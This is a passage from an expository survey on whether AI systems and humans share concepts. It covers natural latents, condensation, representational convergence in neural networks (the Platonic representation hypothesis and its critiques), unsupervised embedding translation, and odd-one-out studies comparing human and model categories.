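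The proof also gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Every latent that mediates contains the natural one, so the natural latent is the most compact explanation of how the observations are connected. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents. They expect the same of systems that must cope with some unreliable inputs, because a natural latent shows up in every observation. These expectations about how learning works are plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish them.

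### A coin flipped 1,000 times

In most realistic cases the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, and its unknown bias is 60% heads. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> be the first 500 flips and *X*<sub>2</sub> the other 500. Given the bias, the halves are independent, so the bias mediates exactly. Each half gives a good estimate of the bias, usually between 56% and 64%. But 500 flips can't distinguish a bias of 60% from one of 60.01%, so redundancy holds only for a rounded version of the bias. Rounding slightly weakens mediation, because unusually many heads in the first half are still some evidence that the true bias is near the top of the range that rounds to the same value.

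How much error does this cause? We can measure uncertainty by entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record an outcome. The result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and something you already know has none. *H*(Λ | *X*) is the entropy that remains in Λ once you know *X*. If neither observation leaves more than ε<sub>red</sub> bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, and Bob's latent misses perfect mediation by at most ε<sub>med</sub> bits, then

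$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only a small error in the translation.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Alice's latent is the side that came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the bias. The first batch determines Alice's latent exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same majority side, except when the coin is close to fair, and leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Bob's latent mediates perfectly, so by the formula, the translation error is at most about 0.12 bits. That is roughly the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question when you are 98% sure of the answer. Since only one of the two batches contributes error, a more careful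 calculation halves the limit to 0.058 bits.

If Alice instead uses the exact number of heads in the first batch as her latent, it fails redundancy. It mediates as well as Bob's latent, the coin's bias, because once you know the number, the order of the flips gives no further information about the second batch. But the second batch reveals the number only roughly. Even if Bob knows that the bias is 60%, he can infer only that Alice's number is probably between 570 and 630. That leaves about six bits of uncertainty, so he can't recover the exact number.

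The result also depends on how we divide the observations. A single flip reveals very little about the bias, so the bias would badly fail the redundancy condition if we treated each flip as a separate observation. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about a die rolled 1,000 times, and recommend grouping the rolls into large batches. Alice and Bob must agree on a division for the theorem to apply.

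### What the guarantee requires in practice

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions, and *Natural Latents* has no version for agents who only nearly agree. But they need to agree only about the two observations. An AI system might forecast storms far better than any person and still make the same predictions as people about whether two photographs show the same dog. The guarantee is therefore more likely to cover familiar subjects than those on which AI outperforms us.

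If we let the machine be Alice, the theorem helps narrow down where alien concepts could occur. Suppose people predict two observations as well as the machine does, and have a latent that mediates between them. Any natural latent the machine uses for those observations is then a function of the human one. An alien concept would have to either fail redundancy or involve something that people predict differently or can't fully explain.

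Natural latents must also exist for the concepts people care about. An exact one exists only if some feature of one observation always matches some feature of the other, and the observations are otherwise independent. Temperature comes close, because any small region of a gas at equilibrium reveals the temperature, and beyond that its molecules tell you almost nothing about a distant region. Another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a system that preserves one quantity while scrambling everything else. When you stir milk into tea, for instance, the swirls soon disappear but the amount of milk stays the same, so the amount should be a natural latent between the cup now and the cup in ten minutes.

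It is harder to find one for whether a particular promise was sincere. The person's words, tone and later behaviour are each some evidence, but none settles the question. Larger observations sometimes help, as they did with the coin. A year of someone's conduct may reveal whether they are generally honest, and so may the following year, but that wouldn't settle whether they meant a particular promise. Many human goals depend on concepts like this, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they can be translated.

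Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists. If Bob's latent were a complete video recording, some function of the pixels would determine whether there is a rabbit, but finding that function is the hard part of recognising rabbits. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

Wentworth and Lorell begin from Quine's problem, but their theorem doesn't refute him either. A latent that tracks rabbits and one that tracks rabbit stages are functions of each other, so translation between them is successful by the theorem's standard, even though this doesn't determine which of the two "gavagai" refers to.

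### Condensation

The theorem concerns a single latent that explains a connection between observations. People and AI systems have large collections of concepts, most of which are relevant to only some observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole collections of concepts.

Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) uses the analogy of an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained the equations, a clerk would have to fetch the explanation twice for a visitor who asked about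 both subjects. Putting the explanation in a third notebook with both tags avoids this.

Condensation sorts information so that you can answer typical questions using small parts of it. Demski calls this "local relevance" in *Condensation and relevance* (2026). Ordinary data compression instead aims to make the whole collection as small as possible, and you usually have to unpack a compressed file before you can look anything up in it.

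Kirchner's words show how the scoring works. This time the coin picks a topic and we draw three words. The topic takes one bit to record, and once you know the topic, each word takes one more. Without the topic, a word takes two bits. We could store the words in three ways:

- Separately: each word has its own notebook, which uses two bits.
- With a shared topic: one notebook, tagged with all three words, contains the topic, and each word has a one-bit notebook of its own.
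- With a misfiled topic: the topic notebook is tagged only with words 2 and 3, so the notebook for word 1 has to store the whole word.

| Question | Fewest bits possible | Separate words | Shared topic | Misfiled topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three words? | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

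Only the shared topic gives the lowest possible cost for every question. Eisenstat proved that if two systems of notebooks come close enough to the lowest possible costs, their contents must approximately correspond. Kirchner notes that the correspondence is between each notebook combined with the more general ones above it, so two systems may divide the same information differently between levels.

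In this example the topic is also a natural latent, and the two theories agree. In Wentworth's theory, Alice can recover her natural latent from any latent Bob uses that mediates, however untidy. Condensation guarantees a match only if both agents organise their information efficiently. But it also covers concepts that are relevant to only some observations, and details of a single observation, which Demski believes Wentworth's theory leaves out.

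According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective because it suggests one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat is more interested in what different agents have in common. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't yet reflect this difference, since it also describes conditions under which only one set of concepts is correct, apart from relabelling.

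Condensation has serious limits of its own. Demski notes that some data can't be organised to bring the effort of fetching information anywhere near the minimum. The theory also ignores the effort of computing with that information, which matters a great deal to any real mind. The rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag is hard to justify, except that the results depend on it.

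Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes a case where concepts correspond without matching one to one. A point moves one step up or down at random each second, and two people summarise its path by noting its position at selected moments, some dividing the path into long stretches and others into shorter ones. If they choose different moments, no entry in one summary will equal an entry in the other. Yet each person can estimate any of the other's entries fairly well from a few of their own. A human concept might similarly correspond to a small group of machine concepts, and a search for a single match would miss that correspondence. Eisenstat leaves open whether this is the best correspondence possible in such cases.

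Kirchner tried the scoring on small language models, comparing features from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list) with features from two simpler methods. On artificial data with known shared concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories. It did worse than one of the simpler methods on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first, because it split that concept into many separate yes-or-no features. The trial suggests that the score measures something real, but Kirchner did not test whether two systems with good scores find the same concepts, which Eisenstat's theorem predicts.

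### Networks that almost agree

Neural networks trained on the same data rarely make exactly the same predictions, so what happens when they almost do? Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, investigate this using identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's outputs determine what is inside it. They consider networks that turn an input *x* into a list of *M* numbers, **f**(*x*), and have another list, **g**(*y*), for each possible output *y*. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The larger the total, the more probable the output:

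$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\mathbf f(x)\cdot\mathbf g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\mathbf f(x)\cdot\mathbf g(y')}}$$

Many image classifiers work this way, and so do language models in the GPT family, for which *y* is the next word or piece of a word.

Earlier researchers had shown that if two such networks give identical probabilities for every input, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation:

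$$\mathbf f(x)=A\,\mathbf f'(x)$$

Here *A* is a fixed grid of numbers that rotates, stretches or skews one network's representations to produce the other's. The result requires the lists to vary in all *M* dimensions, which is called the diversity condition. Language models can easily meet it because they have far more possible outputs than dimensions. So if two of these networks meet the condition and always make the same predictions, a simple translation between their representations must exist.

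Nearly perfect agreement between two networks' predictions does not guarantee a linear translation between their representations. Nielsen and colleagues measure disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average penalty, in log-probability, for using one network's predictions when the other's are correct. They prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation comes close to matching the representations.

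In their construction, one network places images of each category in a cluster, with the clusters arranged around a circle. A second network uses the same circle but shuffles the clusters, moving each category's output list along with its cluster. Both networks classify the images correctly. Lengthening the output lists makes both networks more confident and brings their predictions closer together. In a simulation, the divergence between their predictions fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity, for which 1 is a perfect match, never rose above 0.001.

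Perfect agreement guarantees far more than almost perfect agreement because it requires two networks to match even on the probabilities of very unlikely answers. When a network is almost certain that a photograph shows a truck, the rest of its arrangement shows up only in those tiny probabilities, such as whether it assigns slightly more to "ship" than to "horse". The divergence barely counts them, so it can be close to zero even when the two networks' arrangements are very different.

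The shuffled networks still make nearly the same predictions, and you can tell from either one's activations which category an image belongs to. Their categories therefore translate, although no linear transformation can translate them. The networks differ in which categories they place close together, so in the opening section's terms, they don't treat the same items as similar.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar shuffle in real networks. They trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with two-dimensional representations so that they could plot them. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The two networks classified new images almost equally well, but the linear similarity of their representations was only 0.55. The divergence between their predictions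 was about 1.1, which is far from small, so this result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't confirm the theorem.

Nielsen and colleagues also propose a stricter measure of disagreement, based on how log-probabilities vary, so that unlikely answers count properly. If two networks are within ε of each other on this measure and meet some further conditions, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. This limit is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ε to be under 0.25 for two dimensions and under 0.0005 for 1,000. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, so the limit is uninformative for them. All of these results concern the final representation layer, and extending them to earlier layers is an open problem.

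Larger networks may end up more alike. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained networks with layers between 16 and 256 units wide on a simple artificial task. The wider networks were closer to one another on the stricter measure, and their representations were more similar. These networks were tiny compared with a modern language model, and the theory doesn't explain why width should help.

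## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representation?

Two networks can make nearly the same predictions and still arrange their categories quite differently, as Nielsen and colleagues proved. Only measurement can show how often this happens in practice. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different tasks, are converging on one statistical model of reality, and that more capable networks are closer to it. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. Training photographs or sentences are like the shadows, and Huh and colleagues think that networks are recovering a model of whatever casts them. The idea resembles Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, but its support comes mainly from comparing existing networks.

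### How to compare two networks

Researchers compare two networks by checking which items each network represents similarly. Comparing their activations number by number would be meaningless, because one network may use 768 numbers where another uses 4,096, and even in networks of the same size, the fifth number in one may be unrelated to the fifth number in the other.

Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Both networks process the same *n* items. For each item *i*, we list the *k* items whose activations are closest to it in network A, and call this list *S*<sub>A</sub>(*i*). We do the same for network B, and work out what share of the two lists is the same:

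$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose *k* is 3 and the item is a photograph of a spaniel. Network A's nearest neighbours are a poodle, a wolf and a fox, while network B's are a poodle, a wolf and a cat. They share two of the three, so the spaniel scores 2/3. The networks' overall score is the average over all items. The same method can compare an image network with a language model if every photograph has a caption. We check whether the photographs nearest to the spaniel are the ones whose captions are nearest to the spaniel's caption.

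Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses more information. It starts from a table for each network showing how similar its activations are for every pair of items. After subtracting averages, we have tables *K* and *L*, and CKA measures how well they match:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the tables are the same apart from their overall scale. If network B kept the arrangement within its animals and within its vehicles but moved the two groups much further apart, no item's nearest neighbours would change. The overlap would therefore stay the same, but CKA would usually fall. Huh and colleagues preferred to compare neighbours because it may not matter exactly how similar a network's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, are. They had also tried CKA and found only a very weak trend,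 so their conclusion depended on the choice of measure from the start.

### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared the representations of 78 image networks by measuring how much the networks agreed on the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested how many of 19 classification tasks each network could do well. The networks that did well on many tasks had representations more similar to one another than those of the weaker networks.

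Huh and colleagues then compared image networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks. But the highest score was 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated networks would average about 0.01 on any one pair of layers, and somewhat more here because the researchers reported the best match among many pairs. They leave open whether 0.16 means poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. More detailed captions raised the scores, so the scores may be low partly because captions omit some of what the pictures show.

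A different test, called stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. If the combined network still works, the later layers must be able to use the other network's representation. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi successfully stitched together a network trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise places. The early layers were easier to exchange than the later ones.

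### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a network has to learn, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Many different representations can separate cats from dogs, but fewer can also support counting them and naming their breeds. Larger networks should also be better at finding the best representation, if there is one. A huge network could still find a needlessly complicated solution of its own, so Huh and colleagues also appeal to evidence that training tends to favour simple solutions.

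They support this with some mathematics about an idealised world, which consists of a series of events. A program learns to tell observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. Under certain conditions, its best possible representation **f** satisfies

$$\mathbf f(a)\cdot\mathbf f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of *a* and *b* occurring near each other, and *c* is a constant. In other words, the program treats two things as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance. If cups appear near saucers eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 2.1, and if they appear together only as often as chance predicts, it is 0.

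Suppose also that every event produces its own image and its own sentence, with nothing lost. Images then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a program trained only on images and one trained only on sentences will learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found something like this for colours. They arranged colours by which ones occur near each other in photographs, and the result roughly matched the arrangement in language models trained only on text.

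Real observations do lose information. Huh and colleagues admit that no description fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech. Networks can also solve a task well without sharing a representation. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified kind of network that can converge perfectly, even though most of the solutions with the lowest possible error are not the shared one. Success at the task can't explain the convergence in that model, so the explanation must be in how training arrives at one of these equally good solutions rather than another.

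### Similarity that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. When a network has far more dimensions than there are test items, even random activations can give each item a direction nearly perpendicular to all the others. Each item is then similar only to itself, so the similarity tables of any two such networks look alike and CKA is high. The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, and deeper networks provide more chances for a high score by luck.

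To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so that a picture of a bridge might go with a caption about frogs. They repeat the whole comparison many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

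If the original score *s* is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.20. Any score below 0.25 becomes 0.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language networks from the same families that Huh and colleagues had used. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure that compares whole representations, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA limited to short distances showed no similarity after calibration, so the networks seemed to match in which items are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are.

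Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed about everything would also agree about neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than the original figure.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

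Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Overlap uses only small neighbourhoods and ignores distances, while CKA uses all the items and depends on how similar each pair is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that either difference could therefore explain Gröger and colleagues' result. The paper separates the two by adding a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances, then making both this measure and the neighbour measure gradually more sensitive to distance.

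The new measure uses a minimum spanning tree, which is like a road network that connects every town using as little road as possible. You et al. build such a tree from each network's activations and measure the share of links that two trees have in common. All 204 pairs of networks shared more links than chance would predict, and the overlap generally rose with network size. Pairs that shared more links also tended to share more neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

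That correlation is less surprising than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. The tree-based measure also captures something about how whole groups connect, but it is far from independent of the local measure.

To bring in distance, You and colleagues gave each shared link or neighbour less credit the more the two networks disagreed about its length:

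$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

*D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub> are the two distances, each relative to the typical large distance in its own network. τ is used differently here than before, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table gives the average calibrated scores as a percentage of their values when distance didn't count.

| Test | Credit if distances differ by 20% | Neighbour score | Tree score |
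|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ignored | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 83% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 16% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | almost none | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because a stricter test gives less credit for the same disagreement. When τ is 0.01, even a 1% difference in distance loses more than 60% of the credit, and few real networks could be expected to pass. The more informative result is that larger networks lost more and more of their advantage over smaller ones as You and colleagues tightened the test, both for neighbours and for trees. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text networks. The choice between a local and a global comparison made much difference only in the strictest tests. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of the image and language pairs still beat chance on neighbours, but only 40.2% did on trees.

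In terms of the earlier Ana and Ben example, the networks increasingly place the same animals near each other, but they match much less closely in how far apart they place a dolphin and a horse.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They suggest that networks represent an item roughly as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes. The representation of a spaniel might combine directions for "animal", "furry" and "pet". If two networks detect the same attributes, items that share many attributes will be neighbours in both, but the distances will differ if one network gives "pet" much more weight than the other. As evidence, they report that attributes extracted from image and text networks with sparse autoencoders often matched better across the two kinds of network than the original activations did.

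### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks organise texts in the same way, we should be able to translate between them without being told which activations correspond. Similarly, you could match two unlabelled maps of the same towns by the pattern of the towns, even if one map were turned sideways. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with text embeddings in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that summarise whole passages, and search programs use them to find passages with similar meanings.

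Their program, vec2vec, received a million embeddings from each of two models. The two sets came from different passages, so no pairs existed for it to learn from. It learned to convert both kinds of embedding into a shared form and back out again, under several constraints:

- Another network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from real embeddings.
- Translating an embedding into the other model's form and back should return the original.
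- Texts that were similar before translation should be about as similar afterwards.

For one pair of models, removing the second constraint, the third constraint, or the check for fakes within the shared form meant that the translations matched the right text no more often than chance.

To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated a text's embedding from one model to another and looked for the closest match among 8,192 of the second model's embeddings. Across 20 pairings of five text-only models, the closest match was correct 82% to 100% of the time. In six pairings, the two models had the same basic design and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings found the right match about 0% of the time, so these pairings are the real test of the method. The translations also kept some of the meaning. For one pair of models, another program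 could recover some information from 80% of a small sample of company emails, using only the emails' translated embeddings.

The method did worse when the texts or models were less alike. On medical records, accuracy between models of different designs ranged from 1% to 60%. Translation into CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, was correct at most 35% of the time, and translation out of it at most 72%. Training was also unreliable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Accuracy for one pair of models dropped to 1% when only 10,000 embeddings from one of them were used instead of a million, though 50,000 were enough to reach 81%.

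So shared structure can be enough for translation, at least between models that process the same kind of data for similar purposes. This goes further than the theorem about natural latents, which provides no way to find the translation. But the two sets of passages came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, so they covered nearly the same topics. A machine that had learned about things people never write about would be much harder to match in this way. The method also only translates one list of numbers into another, so a person can't learn from it what either list means.

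### A shared world or shared data?

Networks might be alike because they all learned from data made by people. People choose what to photograph and what to write about it, so human interests shape both photographs and captions. If everyone photographs wolves in snow, networks trained on different sets of photographs could all group wolves with snow, and this agreement would reflect how people take photographs rather than what wolves are like. Huh and colleagues raise the related worry that developers often aim for systems that reason as humans do, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

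Existing results fit both explanations. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. This may be because more examples of a word help a network represent what it stands for more accurately. But the same pattern would appear if the examples only helped the network represent how people use the word.

Experiments on networks that learn to predict a simulated environment come closer to testing this. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained programs to predict what would happen next in tasks such as moving through a maze or pushing an object. Each program took its input from a different ready-made image network. Early in training, the programs usually had less neighbour overlap with one another than the image networks did, but the overlap often rose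 again as they learned, so they probably didn't just inherit their similarity from the image networks. One program, whose image network had an older design, stayed different throughout. But all the programs learned from the same environment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared world.

A better experiment would keep the world the same and change how the data are selected. Researchers could train one network on photographs that people chose to take, and another on footage from randomly placed cameras, or on radar. If the two became more alike as they grew more capable, human choices would be a poor explanation for the similarity. Researchers could also plant a false pattern, for example by training several networks only on pictures in which every wolf stands in snow, and others on pictures of wolves in many different places. The Platonic hypothesis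 would gain support if the two groups became more alike as they grew more capable, and lose support if networks only became more alike within each group. The hypothesis doesn't imply that networks can recover facts that their data leave out entirely.

If networks converge because they learned their categories from us, they should have many categories we recognise. In some ways, this is more encouraging for shared concepts than if the world itself causes the convergence. But it gives us less reason to expect recognisable categories in future systems that learn mostly from their own experiments or from instruments. If the world itself causes the convergence, the similarity should last longer.

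### What a representation is about

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) objects that similarity between networks can't show what their representations are about. The paper draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a system usually enters some state when a dog is in view, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes the same state. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes a mistake. But if a state represents whatever causes it, we could equally say that this one represents "dog or badly lit horse" and is never wrong. The dog also causes the state through a pattern of light, so we need a reason to say that the state is about the dog and not the light.

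Two networks could have the same state, make the same mistake about the horse, and score perfectly on every measure of similarity. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. Whether those structures represent reality is a separate question, which they think depends on what a state does for the system, including how later parts of the network use it and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. On some theories, a state's function has to come from evolution, which would rule out networks, but Landau and Keren favour Shea's view that learning can also supply it.

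This objection works against the grand version of the Platonic hypothesis. It matters less for translation because, as with Quine's rabbit stages, we can translate without deciding what either network's state is about. We do need to decide that to say that a network has made a mistake, or to predict what it will do when a dog looks unusual or something else looks like a dog. Studying the causal steps inside networks, as Landau and Keren suggest, would help here. Researchers could change the light and the animal separately and see which change affects the network's later decisions.

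### From networks to people

Even complete agreement between networks wouldn't show that they represent things as humans do. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats similarity to human brains as a separate prediction that needs its own test. If networks are approaching an ideal representation of reality, and human brains share that representation, then larger and more broadly trained networks should resemble brains more closely. Comparing networks with one another can't support the further assumption about brains.

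People and AI systems might not arrive at the same representation, because they learn in different ways and use what they learn for different purposes. People learn by moving around, touching things and getting hungry, while a language model may have only text. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that do many tasks well and have enough information in common. Two networks that monitor crops from infrared satellite images might group fields in almost the same way because both detect water stress, while a farmer would sort the same fields into wheat and barley.

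## Do AI systems divide up the world as people do?

Researchers can test whether an AI system groups things as people do by asking both the same questions. They often use an odd-one-out task like the one that separated Ana from Ben in the opening section. A person or a program gets three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car.

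The third object changes which properties are relevant. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine. Several of the studies below use 4.7 million human answers about 1,854 everyday objects. These cover only 0.44% of the roughly one billion possible triplets, so researchers fit a model to predict the rest.

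### From answers to a similarity space

The model gives each object *i* a list of numbers, **x**<sub>i</sub>, with one number for each dimension and none below zero. To find how similar two objects are, it multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The probability that someone pairs *i* with *j*, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is then

$$P(i,j\mid i,j,k)=\frac{e^{\mathbf x_i\cdot\mathbf x_j}}{e^{\mathbf x_i\cdot\mathbf x_j}+e^{\mathbf x_i\cdot\mathbf x_k}+e^{\mathbf x_j\cdot\mathbf x_k}}$$

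A fitting program starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the formula gives high probabilities to the answers people actually gave. It also pushes most of the numbers to zero, so that each object has only a few properties. Nobody chooses the dimensions in advance. Researchers name them afterwards by looking at which objects score highest on each. Here are some invented numbers for the tomato example:

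| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The formula gives a 79% chance that someone pairs the tomato with the milk when the third object is a table. Replacing the table with wine lowers the chance to 5%, because milk and wine are then by far the closest pair.

People often disagree about the odd one out, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every answer. Researchers estimate the best possible accuracy, called the noise ceiling, by giving the same triplets to many people. The ceiling for this collection is about 67%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

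### How far people differ from one another

The noise ceiling suggests that there may be no single human way of dividing up the world. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or one politician, and answered each question twice. The two answers matched 88% of the time, so people weren't just guessing.

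A program then grouped people who answered alike, allowing for this inconsistency and using fewer groups where the data permitted. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The researchers also applied a method from ecology for estimating how many species have been missed, and concluded that at least ten to thirty variants of even common nouns exist in the population. Two people picked at random had a 14% to 70% chance of sharing a variant for an animal, depending on the animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician.

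Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62% across the words. These can't be simple rates of matching answers, because on questions with two options, people who guess will match about half the time. The groups are better evidence, and a second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, found similar numbers of groups. Most people in it agreed that seals are slippery, but there was less agreement about whether seals are graceful.

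Some of these differences may be in what people believe or emphasise rather than in their concepts, as in the arthritis example. The participants were mostly unaware of the variation. They typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

An AI system can therefore be as close to people as they are to one another without matching everyone. We need to compare how well it agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. Even if the two levels are close, people and the system may still misunderstand each other.

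### Same choices, different reasons

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave two AI systems the odd-one-out task. ChatGPT-3.5 received a written description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Each answered the same 4.7 million triplets as the human participants. The researchers fitted a separate set of 66 dimensions to each system's answers and to the human answers.

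| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the same system's new choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Dimensions that matter for a typical object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

The first two rows measure how orderly each system's choices were, not how often it agreed with people. The third row compares the systems' dimensions with people's, and about half to two-thirds of each system's dimensions had a close human counterpart (a correlation above 0.4). People and both systems had dimensions for animals, food and transport, but only people had dimensions for red, white and black. The systems sometimes divided things more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables or livestock where people seemed to rely on broader ones.

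ChatGPT-3.5's lack of colour dimensions isn't surprising, because it received dictionary-style definitions that often don't mention colour. But Gemini received the photographs and still had no dimensions for specific colours. Both systems are now old, and Du and colleagues made only a small comparison with GPT-4, which still differed noticeably from people.

Like Ana and Cleo, two systems can choose the same odd one out for different reasons. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared the 4.7 million human answers with 20 million simulated answers from VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. For each triplet, they treated the two pictures with the most similar activations as the network's pair. The similarities fitted to the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.55.

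Raters who didn't know which dimensions came from people judged that most of the human ones were about meaning, such as whether something is food. The network relied much more on appearance, or on a mixture of the two. Its closest match to the human "animal" dimension gave low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and wire mesh. The network may have learned to detect things that often appear with animals, much as the wolf classifier had learned to detect snow.

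Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much each choice changed. In a sizeable share of triplets, the network and people made the same choice while relying on very different dimensions. CLIP, the image-and-text model, was also biased towards appearance, but less so.

### Broad and narrow categories

Human categories form levels. A spaniel is a dog, a dog is an animal, and an animal is a living thing. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that image networks matched people much better at some of these levels than at others. They collected a new dataset, called Levels, in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. In some questions the pictures came from very different categories, in some they all came from one category, and in others two came from one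 category and the third didn't.

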